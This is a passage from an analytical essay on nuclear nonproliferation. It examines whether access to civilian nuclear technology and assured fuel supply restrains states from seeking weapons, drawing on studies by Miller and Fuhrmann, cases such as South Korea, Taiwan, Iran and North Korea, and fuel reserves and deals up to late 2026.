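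Miller concedes that his tests have little statistical power because these events are so rare. The tests cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction, although a large positive one looks unlikely. His conclusion did not change when he restricted the data to the years after 1968, when the treaty existed.

Countries that signed nuclear agreements often had no power reactors. Miller lists 24 countries that had signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. He codes five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) as having pursued nuclear weapons. A study of agreements may treat these five as countries that received civilian help and then sought a bomb, while Miller treats them as countries that sought one without an energy programme. Both descriptions are accurate, but a government with a signed agreement and no reactor had much less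 to lose from a supply cutoff than one whose power stations ran on imported fuel.

### How help can both tempt and restrain

A simple calculation shows how Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. Suppose a government values having a bomb at V, and building one costs K. With probability p, other governments discover the attempt and respond, in which case it loses civilian supplies and other benefits worth L. Leaving aside the chance that the programme fails, the attempt is worthwhile only if

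V > K + pL.

Civilian help usually lowers K, which is Fuhrmann's point. It may also raise p, because reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it raises L if the country comes to depend on supplies that others can withhold. Say that help cuts K from 50 to 40 but raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 and L from 20 to 60. The bomb now has to be worth 76 to justify the attempt, where before it had to be worth 56. If suppliers would never cut the country off, L drops out and the same help lowers the threshold from 50 to 40. (The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities.)

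Miller's figures on intelligence and sanctions support the part about p, with one qualification. When a country had an energy programme, American agencies underestimated its weapons programme much less often but overestimated it far more often, so their assessments were not clearly more accurate, though even an exaggerated suspicion can bring pressure on a government. His data come only from assessments that the United States has declassified, which may not be typical.

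When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a country that lost one supplier could not count on finding another.

This also explains why different kinds of help might have different effects. A supplier can stop selling fuel, but it can't take back an engineer's training. An enrichment plant makes a bomb cheaper to build and frees its owner from imported fuel, so it lowers both K and L. Miller similarly explains the difference between his results and Fuhrmann's by arguing that losing a whole energy programme is a far greater loss than losing a cooperation agreement. Even training may not always give a state the capability that suppliers fear. Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation can subtly hamper a developing country's capacity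 to make weapons by giving its scientists more independence from the government that hoped to use them.

Sweden wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb. In the late 1940s it designed its energy programme partly to lay the foundation for one, with reactors that used natural uranium and heavy water. But much of the heavy water came from the United States under a cooperation agreement, and using it for weapons would have violated the agreement's spirit. By 1963 Swedish officials had also worked out that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage countries to choose such reactors, and the fuel came with American inspections. Miller counts the resulting dependence as one significant reason among several why Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb. Cheap supply helped draw Sweden away from the technology it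 would have needed for a bomb, which is how advocates of access guarantees hope such guarantees will work.

States can become more capable of building nuclear weapons and still refrain from building them. According to data Miller cites, 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Some of these countries are hedging, which means they are keeping open the option of building weapons later.

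### Who gets help and who signs

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because countries with reactors differ from countries without them in ways that also affect their interest in a bomb.

Researchers may wrongly attribute a country's nuclear weapons ambitions to civilian help that came later. In France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, construction of power reactors began only after the weapons programme had started. Argentina is the only country in Miller's data with a power reactor running before it began to pursue weapons, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb. To reduce the risk of this error, Miller checked whether a country began pursuing weapons in the year after he recorded the reactor.

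Suppliers choose which states to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers acted mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally, and found very little evidence that concern about non-proliferation guided them. If he is right, much civilian help was not given in exchange for restraint. Many recipients would also have had a powerful backer, and a low rate of weapons-seeking among them could be due to that backer's protection.

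Kroenig tried to correct for selection bias by pairing states that had received sensitive help with similar states that had not. This raised the estimated effect to more than 1,200 percent. But pairing can account only for differences that researchers can measure, such as wealth and alliances. The most important difference is how badly each government wanted a bomb, and nobody has a measure of that.

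The treaty raises the same problem in reverse, since a government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by signing. Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire weapons, but this would be expected even if the treaty had no effect. In a 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how favourable each state was towards non-proliferation in general and allowed for that when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue weapons, which makes it harder to attribute the difference entirely to uninterested states joining. But membership brings inspections and a legal obligation as well as easier civilian trade, and the study does not show how much the trade contributed.

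Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of civilian technology drew some states into the treaty after suppliers tightened their conditions. This evidence comes closer to isolating the effect of access. Egypt seems to fit the pattern. It signed in 1968 but ratified only in 1981, when it was trying to buy Western power reactors.

Even taken together, the results that access brings states into the treaty and that the treaty restrains its members do not show that access leads to restraint. The states that joined to get reactors may not be the ones that membership restrained. Some of them may never have wanted a bomb, and a government that does want one can join and cheat, as Iraq and Libya did.

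### South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

South Korea and Taiwan avoid part of this difficulty, because both governments wanted a bomb, began work on one and then stopped under pressure.

President Park Chung-hee's government began its weapons programme in the early 1970s. The United States had told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence and had withdrawn one of its two divisions from South Korea. Park's officials planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. They were also starting an ambitious nuclear energy programme with an American-supplied reactor, and wanted more reactors from Canada.

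After India's test in 1974, Washington scrutinized such purchases more closely and pressed Seoul to cancel the French plant. It threatened to cut off nuclear supplies and warned that the wider relationship, including security ties, was at risk. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul gave up reprocessing. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and abandoned the French contract early the next year. Oil prices had risen sharply in 1973, and Drezner and Solingen, both cited by Miller, think losing nuclear supplies would have wrecked the country's plans for energy independence. Solingen adds that the economy might have stalled.

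Taiwan started its weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The government obtained a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that produced India's plutonium, and sought reprocessing technology in Europe. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and planned to replace much of that with power reactors that ran on American fuel. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. This is unusually direct evidence that access affected a decision. However, Miller's source for the meeting is a master's thesis written more than thirty years later, which is weak support for such an important point.

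In both cases Washington controlled the fuel, the weapons sales and the defence commitment, and both governments knew it. Miller himself says that threats to abandon the two allies and cut their aid played a key role. By giving up the reprocessing plant, Park kept both his reactors and his American troops, so nobody can tell from his decision which one he was trying to keep. The two concerns may also have reinforced each other, since a government that doubts its protector may worry more about its fuel.

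Taiwan's later history offers a rough test of whether fear of losing fuel was the main restraint. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980. Taiwan's dependence on nuclear power grew, and by 1985 six reactors supplied about half its electricity. If fear of losing fuel was the main restraint, it should have grown too. But Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed weapons-related work until one of them, Chang Hsien-yi, defected in 1988 and Washington forced the government to stop. This second attempt suggests that security mattered more than fuel in the decision to seek a bomb. Dependence on American fuel may still have made it easier for Washington to end the programme both times.

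Neither case shows that access to civilian nuclear power kept a state from starting a weapons programme. Both governments started one while they hoped to expand civilian nuclear power, and they backed down once the United States noticed and explicitly threatened them. Washington later made its terms for Taiwan more explicit. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses a civilian cooperation agreement that required Taiwan to renounce making nuclear fuel, as the United Arab Emirates had done in 2009.

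### Protection, sanctions and collusion

A nuclear-armed ally is the most obvious alternative explanation for restraint. In Kroenig's main model, states with a defence pact with a nuclear power had a risk of acquiring weapons about 80 percent lower than that of similar states without one. The estimate is only weakly significant, and the effect fades among states that already had weapons programmes. Britain and France built bombs despite their alliance with the United States, so an ally's protection is no more reliable than civilian reactors at preventing proliferation. Such protection probably explains much of the restraint of Japan and West Germany, which are often cited as successes of the peaceful-use bargain. Miller finds that countries with energy programmes are more likely than others to have a nuclear-armed ally. He controls for this in some of his models, but a yes-or-no measure of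 alliance does not capture how much a government trusted its ally.

In the earlier calculation, an alliance reduces V, because a protected state has less need for a bomb, and it adds to L if the protector threatens to leave.

Sanctions are harder to separate from access, since a fuel cutoff is itself a sanction. In a 2014 article, Miller argued that the record makes sanctions look less effective than they are. A state that depends heavily on the United States and expects punishment will not start a weapons programme, so it is never sanctioned. The states that do go ahead are mostly those with little to lose from American sanctions, and when sanctions fail to stop them, observers conclude that sanctions don't work. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a state deterred by the threat of sanctions looks the same as one that never wanted a bomb.

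The failures show that a threat to end supply works only if a government believes that the supplier will carry it out and that restraint will preserve or restore supply. The United States did not threaten France, which had the bomb before Washington adopted a stricter policy in the mid-1960s. It sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the penalties when other interests seemed more important. South Africa's government believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if it stopped its weapons programme, so the sanctions gave it no reason to change course.

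Coe and Vaynman (2015) give less weight to the bargain and argue that the non-proliferation regime rests on collusion between the great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union each had an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb, and each could restrain its own allies and clients so long as the other did the same. In their view, the treaty helped the superpowers coordinate, and weaker states accepted it because their patrons gave them little choice. The superpowers settled the ban before most of the peaceful-use clauses, which fits this account.

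The collusion account also fits the cases where nonproliferation failed. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all built weapons, and neither superpower could or would fully control them. But each superpower still needed ways to control its clients' nuclear programmes, and Moscow used fuel supply and safeguards for this, much as Washington did with its allies. In Coe and Vaynman's account, access to civilian nuclear technology was therefore a way to deny states weapons, even if the recipients never regarded it as a fair exchange.

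### Which version of the claim the record supports

Civilian nuclear benefits were not enough to keep every state from seeking weapons. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had civilian nuclear energy programmes, and South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes despite their hopes for nuclear power.

The claim that access is necessary for restraint is no better supported, although the evidence against it is less direct. Austria built a power reactor and then decided in a 1978 referendum not to use it. Denmark and Norway never built one. All three are wealthy industrial countries that stayed in the treaty and did not pursue a bomb, so nuclear electricity can't explain their restraint. However, they remained free to buy reactors, and nobody knows how they would have reacted if suppliers had refused. The nuclear record contains no clean test of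 a treaty that imposed the same limits without offering access.

The more modest claim that access makes restraint more likely has reasonable support in one set of cases. Reactors that depend on imported fuel seem to have helped restrain governments that relied on the supplier and expected it to act on a breach. Training and cooperation agreements have a worse record, and help with enrichment or reprocessing has a much worse one. The benefit also depends on which country dominates the market. Miller reports that around 2017 American companies had won export sales for only four of the roughly 60 reactors under construction worldwide, while Russia had become the leading exporter, so Washington could no longer count on having the fuel contracts it had used to pressure Seoul and Taipei.

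Much of this restraint came from the risk of losing supply. A guarantee that held regardless of a state's conduct would remove that risk and leave the state with a cheaper route to a bomb. If the guarantee lasted only as long as the state kept its commitments, defection would still be penalized, and a compliant state would be protected from arbitrary cutoffs. South Korea and Taiwan had no such protection in the 1970s, because the government that judged their compliance also controlled their fuel.

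## What did states do when nuclear fuel supply was not assured?

South Korea and Taiwan could keep their fuel by giving up their weapons programmes. But in 1974 the United States, then almost the only seller of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, stopped taking orders, which shut out other customers that had done nothing wrong. This gave governments a reason to doubt any single foreign supplier.

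### The American halt of 1974 and Brazil's German deal

In mid-1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission suspended new long-term contracts for uranium enrichment because demand exceeded what its three plants could supply. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, it had already signed contracts to supply 307 reactors with a combined capacity of about 273,000 megawatts. It also held requests for another 91,000 megawatts, of which 75,000 came from abroad. The Commission expected to be able to supply about 320,000 megawatts in all, which left it 44,000 short. India's nuclear test came within weeks of the suspension but did not cause it. The shortage was also overstated, because utilities later cancelled many of the reactors for which they had ordered fuel.

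The US government took years to decide how to respond to the uncertain fuel supply. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked for a new study in September 1974. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* found that planned government plants would cover American needs and those of foreign reactors already under contract, but that later demand would require large additions to capacity every year. President Ford wanted private companies to build the new plants, but his bill failed in the Senate in 1976. A strategy paper from that May, held by the Ford Library (1976), shows that White House staff were still drafting an answer on whether the government would start accepting new orders again.

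European governments had started building alternatives before the American halt. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, through the company Urenco, and France had formed the Eurodif consortium in 1973. The halt made these projects easier to justify and helped them find customers. When the United States began taking orders again after about five years, it had to compete. In 1979 an internal memo at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warned that the country was still losing foreign customers, although some of those it listed had cancelled or delayed their reactors. An official told the NRC's commissioners that the government had introduced a contract in 1978 that shared the risk with utilities, whereas the older one had put it on them. For ordinary customers, competition between suppliers probably improved terms more than Article IV of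 the NPT did.

Brazil's response worried Washington most. The Commission had told Brazil that its fuel contracts for two planned reactors were only conditional. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight large reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Brazil had not joined the NPT, but it accepted IAEA inspection of what it bought.

Brazilian officials cited the American halt, and it clearly strengthened the case for buying from Germany. But Brazil had tried to buy German centrifuges in the early 1950s, had rejected the NPT as unequal, and had been discussing nuclear cooperation with West Germany since the late 1960s. The halt seems to have affected the timing and the choice of supplier more than Brazil's nuclear ambitions. The enrichment method Germany supplied never worked commercially, and only one of the deal's eight planned reactors has entered service.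 Meanwhile the Brazilian navy secretly developed its own centrifuges, and the government announced their success in 1987. American attempts to stop the German sale had probably helped persuade Brazilian officers that they needed a fuel source no foreign government could veto.

### New conditions on old contracts

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, Congress deliberately restricted supply. After a grace period of about two years, the act barred exports of reactors and fuel to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not open all its nuclear activities to inspection. Congress applied this condition even to fuel that the United States had already agreed to supply. Those contracts were an obvious target, since many of the reactors that worried Congress depended on them. The act also told the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements, and when the European Community was slow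 to accept talks, the United States held up its fuel for part of 1978. Customers learned that a change in American law could interrupt supply even under a long-term contract.

The act also instructed the president to seek to establish an international fuel authority with its own stockpile, so that states accepting the new conditions would have assured supply. The restrictions took effect on schedule, but governments never created the authority.

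India's two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, became the main test of the act. In 1963 the United States had promised to supply the reactors with enriched fuel for thirty years, and India had agreed to use no other fuel in them. India refused to open all its facilities to inspectors, and in 1980 the NRC declined to license two shipments. President Carter overruled the NRC, and the Senate upheld his decision by two votes. The dispute ended in 1982, when the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel and that India would keep Tarapur under inspection. China and then Russia later supplied the fuel.

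The cutoff changed what India later demanded, though it did not cause India's bomb, which came first, or its preference for reactors that run on natural uranium, which dated from the 1960s. When Indian officials negotiated the agreement with Washington that led to India's 2008 exemption from the Suppliers Group's rules, they insisted on the freedom to stockpile enough fuel to run the inspected reactors for their lifetimes. They also obtained an American promise to bring in other supplier countries if deliveries stopped.

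South Africa lost supply under the same act. It had an American enrichment contract for its Koeberg power reactors but could not take delivery without joining the NPT, so it bought fuel through European intermediaries. It fuelled a research reactor from an enrichment plant it had begun building before the cutoff, and the same plant made the uranium for its bombs. The act did not stop South Africa's reactors or its weapons programme, and it gave the government a civilian reason for a plant it already wanted.

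### Iran's claim on Eurodif

In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent France about $1 billion towards the Eurodif enrichment plant and took an indirect stake that entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output. After the revolution of 1979, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's reactor programme, stopped its payments and asked for its money back. It later claimed its share of the uranium, but France refused to deliver any. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained a shareholder but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

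Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. The grievance is real, but it is mostly a justification for Iran's enrichment programme and does little to explain it. Iran had cancelled the contracts for the reactors that would have used the fuel, and it had no working power reactor until 2011. Its leaders began centrifuge work in the mid-1980s, during the war with Iraq, and secretly bought designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Iran argues that American pressure had blocked its attempts to buy openly. Yet Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, notes that the country also had an active weapons programme until 2003, which fear of losing reactor fuel cannot explain.

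The causal link between fuel supply and enrichment is clearer in a later dispute. The Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s, makes medical isotopes using fuel enriched to 20 percent. Argentina provided a supply of this fuel in the early 1990s, and when it began to run out in 2009, Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. France, Russia and the United States offered fuel if Iran would first send most of its low-enriched uranium abroad. Iran wanted a simultaneous exchange on its own soil. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent itself. The shortage gave Iran a specific reason to take that step, though its leaders may also have welcomed the excuse.

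By May 2025 Iran held 45.5 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in finished fuel for this reactor, enough for seven to eight years. Davenport suggests that earlier trouble in buying fuel partly explains the size of the stock. Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, told reporters in March 2026 that the stock was evidence of a move towards a weapon. Davenport answers that the IAEA had tracked the fuel, that it was too little for a bomb, and that Iran would have had to turn it back into gas to enrich it further. Her technical points about this fuel are persuasive. But Iran also had about 441 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 60 percent, which none of its reactors needed, so it could hardly expect an adversary to believe that the reactor fuel was only a reserve against supply problems.

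### Reactors in return for a freeze in North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors, but the reactors never arrived. By 1994 North Korea had obstructed inspectors and had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal. The United States then negotiated a second deal, which offered North Korea energy in exchange for restraint.

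Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. An international consortium was to build them, with South Korea and Japan paying most of the cost. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised steps towards normal relations and formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

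Most of the oil arrived, but often late, partly because Congress was reluctant to fund it. The reactors fell years behind schedule. The consortium broke ground in 1997 and was supposed to finish in 2003, but it didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002. It completed about a third of the project. The United States kept most of its economic sanctions in place until 2000.

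North Korea kept the plutonium freeze, which inspectors could observe, but in the late 1990s it secretly obtained centrifuges and know-how from Khan's network. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment by name, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced it. American officials confronted the North Koreans in October 2002 and reported that they had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea then denied this. The consortium suspended oil deliveries in November, and within two months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT. It tested a bomb in 2006.

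Some people blame the agreement's collapse on North Korean cheating. North Korea was buying centrifuge technology while the oil was arriving, so late delivery can't be the whole explanation, and its leaders may never have intended to give up the bomb. Others blame the United States for delivering the reactors and normal relations so slowly that North Korea had reason to keep a second option. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that he had wanted to end the agreement and used the intelligence on enrichment to do so. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that ending it was a mistake because it exchanged a distant danger for an immediate one. In 2002 the enrichment programme was probably years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, whereas the plutonium was already in spent fuel at Yongbyon.

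Hecker's argument is strong whichever side broke its commitments first. For eight years the agreement stopped North Korea from separating plutonium, and without it the frozen reactors could have produced enough for dozens of weapons. Energy aid and inspectors together secured restraint on the visible route to a bomb but not on the hidden one. The evidence cannot show whether delivering the reactors on time would have secured restraint there too, because the delays and the secret purchases overlapped.

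### Committees, then stockpiles

Governments tried to make fuel supply more dependable through agreements before they tried uranium reserves. At President Carter's urging, experts from dozens of countries took part in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation between 1977 and 1980. Carter hoped it would build support for moving the world away from plutonium fuel. The experts found no fuel cycle that was technically proof against misuse, and concluded that assured supply and nonproliferation supported each other. All the participants could accept these conclusions, which were not binding.

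The IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply in 1980. Importing states wanted suppliers to stop changing existing contracts unilaterally, while suppliers wanted importers to accept stronger nonproliferation commitments first. The committee worked until 1987 without agreeing on a set of principles. By then, orders for new reactors had fallen and enriched uranium was plentiful, so neither side had much reason to compromise.

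The discovery of Khan's network and of Iran's hidden plants revived the question. ElBaradei, as head of the IAEA, appointed an international group of experts, which reported in February 2005 on multilateral approaches to the fuel cycle. The group proposed better long-term contracts and supply guarantees involving the IAEA and, more ambitiously, that governments place existing enrichment and reprocessing plants under shared ownership and build new ones jointly. Shared ownership would give a state some control over its supplier, which a guarantee does not. But it may also spread knowledge of enrichment, as it did when Khan stole Urenco's centrifuge designs while working for one of its subcontractors in the 1970s.

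Governments chose the modest end. The table compares the three physical reserves that resulted.

| Reserve | Stock of low-enriched uranium | Who decides on release | Main conditions | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, since 2010 | 120 tonnes | IAEA Director General asks, Russia supplies | Supply disruption unrelated to technical or commercial problems; safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | None |
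| American Assured Fuel Supply, since 2011 | About 230 tonnes | US government | Supply disruption; compliance with American export law | None |
| IAEA bank in Kazakhstan, since 2019 | 90 tonnes | IAEA Director General | Disruption from exceptional circumstances; no other source; safeguards agreement in force and kept | None |

Britain also promised not to block exports of enrichment services for political reasons, as long as the buyer keeps its commitments. This promise limits the supplier's own power to cut off a customer, which a stockpile does not do.

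The IAEA's bank is small. According to the IAEA, its 90 tonnes are typically enough for one complete core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or for three reloads, since operators usually replace about a third of the fuel at a time. With a reload every 12 to 18 months, the bank could keep one reactor running for three to four and a half years. A country with six such reactors could refuel half of them once. At the same 30 tonnes per reload, the Russian reserve would provide four reloads and the American one between seven and eight, though the exact numbers depend on the uranium's enrichment level. Taiwan, whose fear of losing fuel was important in the 1970s, could not use the IAEA's bank because it is not a member of the agency.

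Donors paid $150 million to set up the IAEA fuel bank and run it for twenty years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*. They included the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The bank's three-year supply may give a country enough time to find another seller or settle a dispute, but not to build an enrichment plant.

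### Are the reserves useful?

Some critics think the market already assures fuel supply. Utilities hold stocks of fuel and sign contracts years ahead, and they can buy enrichment from several countries. To these critics, a government that wants its own enrichment plant for one or two reactors is wasting money or wants something other than fuel. The 2005 expert group also found that the market was working well, though it still favoured backup guarantees. No one has withdrawn fuel from the reserves, which fits the critics' view. Suppliers could also have behaved better because a backup existed, but the reserves are too small for that to be very likely.

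The market looks less reassuring now than in 2005. Russia is by far the largest supplier of enrichment, and since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 many Western governments have tried to stop buying from it. EFI Foundation's *Fuel Supply for Nuclear Energy Production* (2024) discusses import bans and compulsory long-term contracts with other producers as ways to replace Russian fuel. It warns that before investing in new plants, producers would need to be confident that a ban would last ten years or more.

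The IAEA's fuel bank excludes commercial problems and is well suited to help a state in good standing that loses its supplier in a diplomatic quarrel. Another objection, that reserves protect against commercial trouble but not political cutoffs, is therefore wrong about such a state, though it holds for one whose standing is itself in dispute. Most of the cutoffs in this history followed a test, a refusal of inspections or suspicion of a weapons programme, and India, South Africa and Iran would have failed the bank's conditions when they lost supply. A reserve meant to support nonproliferation could not easily drop those conditions, so a fuel bank will usually be unable to help the governments most likely to face a political cutoff.

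Even an eligible state would face practical obstacles. The bank stores uranium as a gas compound in cylinders, but a reactor needs fuel assemblies made to its own design. The state would still have to find a manufacturer, whose government could refuse an export licence. The bank's first shipment took four weeks to travel from a French port to Russia and then by train to Kazakhstan, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. A buyer in a dispute with Russia might be unable to bring its emergency fuel out by the same route.

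### Giving up a right in return for a service

Suppliers hoped fuel assurances would persuade states to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that exporters guarantee reactor fuel to states that renounced both. Two years later the United States, Russia and four European governments offered backup supply to states that chose not to pursue them. They argued that each new enrichment or reprocessing plant would enable another government to make bomb material at short notice, and that a country with a few reactors could buy fuel far more cheaply than it could make it.

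Many states without enrichment technology refused to renounce it in exchange for fuel supply. They would be making a lasting commitment in return for a service that a supplier could interrupt at any time, and under the non-aligned reading of Article IV they were already free to enrich. The proposals may even have encouraged some states to keep their enrichment options open. Around 2006 Argentina revived its enrichment programme, and South Africa, Australia and Canada showed new interest in enrichment, partly because officials feared that suppliers would soon bar new entrants.

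The fuel reserves went ahead only after their sponsors stopped asking states to renounce rights in return for access. Even so, eight members of the IAEA's board voted against the Russian reserve in 2009. When the board approved the IAEA's own bank in December 2010, none voted against and six abstained. Letting states use the bank without renouncing anything answered the objection about rights, but it also meant that states no longer promised restraint in return for fuel.

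In its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates made a binding commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It has since built four South Korean reactors at Barakah, and in 2012 it signed fuel contracts with six companies so that no single supplier could easily shut the plant down. Non-proliferation experts call the agreement's terms the "gold standard". But the Emirates had no enrichment plant to dismantle, depended on American protection and needed American approval for technology in the Korean reactors. A side document also lets the country ask for new terms if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East a more favourable agreement.

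### Saudi Arabia gets a path to enrichment

On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which had long refused to give up enrichment as the Emirates had. The agreement would last about thirty years and, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), opens a possible path to enrichment in the kingdom after a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. It does not require the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared. Instead, the two governments agreed on bilateral safeguards that cover only facilities under the agreement.

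Saudi Arabia had two sources of leverage that the Emirates lacked or did not use. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports that the kingdom had long said it could turn to China or Russia if it did not reach terms with Washington. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had also said publicly that the kingdom would seek a bomb if Iran built one. Supporters of the deal think American companies can check the Saudi programme better from inside it than by staying out. Alexander Bollfrass, a nuclear expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026) that Washington was at least theoretically willing to transfer highly sensitive technology with less oversight than is standard. The critics have the stronger argument on inspections, since American partners could also have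 taken part under the Additional Protocol.

In early December AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month. President Trump had insisted that it would go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and could still obstruct the agreement in practice. Any Saudi enrichment plant is therefore years away and may never be built, but the Emirates' renunciation already looks like a worse deal than it did in 2009.

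### Iran refuses free fuel

In February 2026, American negotiators offered Iran nuclear fuel if it would stop enriching uranium. American accounts of the terms differ. Witkoff said Iran would stop enriching for ten years while the United States paid for the fuel, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026) reports that the White House described a permanent dismantling of Iran's enrichment plants in return for fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civilian programme. Iran refused and, by Witkoff's account, called free fuel "an assault on our dignity". The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after the last round of talks.

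Witkoff concluded that Iran had only ever wanted to enrich. Davenport finds Iran's refusal of American fuel unsurprising, because Trump had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 while Iran was complying with it, and the United States had bombed Iranian sites in June 2025 during negotiations. Supplying the fuel would also have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and she sees no sign that Witkoff had thought about how to make the promise dependable.

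Distrust is only part of the explanation, however. Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on uranium from Russia, so Tehran can accept imported fuel when it chooses. Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building* quotes Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying before the war that Iran could never accept zero enrichment and that its position came from "a desire for independence and dignity". A better guarantee of fuel would not meet that demand. It might have affected the details, since Iran did offer to pause enrichment for several years. In one version of its plan, reported in i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, Iran would have joined a regional consortium after the pause, much as the 2005 experts had suggested.

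The American and Iranian positions had moved little by late 2026. In September the American ambassador to the United Nations said Washington had offered to sell Iran uranium on terms like those of the Emirates and Iran had refused, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Mike Waltz* (2026). In October Vice President Vance asked for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity, but it was unclear whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). Iran's enrichment has been at a standstill since the strikes of June 2025. But inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites and have never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, about which the IAEA is "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). JNS's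 *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports Iran's position that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it militarily.

By 21 November the talks had stalled. webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reports that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Araghchi said a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a wider settlement, but he ruled out sending the uranium abroad. He also wanted assurances against another war, and asked what use an agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later.

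## When is a promise of access believable enough to hold a rival back?

Araghchi's doubt about whether the other side would keep an agreement applies to any promise of access. Researchers who model bargains between rivals break this doubt into two questions: how likely the supplier is to keep its promise, and what it would lose by breaking it.

A simple inequality shows how much depends on the answers. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and its letters have different meanings from those in the earlier calculation about weapons programmes. A state accepts limits on a technology if

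pA + L ≥ D − c.

Here A is the value of the promised access and p is the chance that the supplier honours the promise. L is the safety the state gains from joining, D is the value of developing the technology alone, and c is the penalty it expects for doing so.

Suppose going alone is worth 100 to a state (D) before a penalty of 30 (c), joining brings a safety gain worth 20 (L), and the promised access is worth 80 (A). Going alone is worth 70 after the penalty, so the promise must be worth at least 50 for the state to join. The state must therefore put the chance of delivery at 0.625 or higher. If the penalty rises to 80, going alone is worth only 20, which the safety gain already matches, so the state would join with no access at all. But if D is 160 and the penalty is 30, the promise would have to be worth 110, so even guaranteed access would not be enough.

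Access is therefore necessary for a particular state only when safety and penalties together don't cover the value of going alone, and sufficient only when pA covers the rest. D and c differ so much between states that neither condition can hold for all states at all times. A leader can raise the penalty instead of improving the promise. With these numbers, 8 more points of penalty lower the required p by a tenth.

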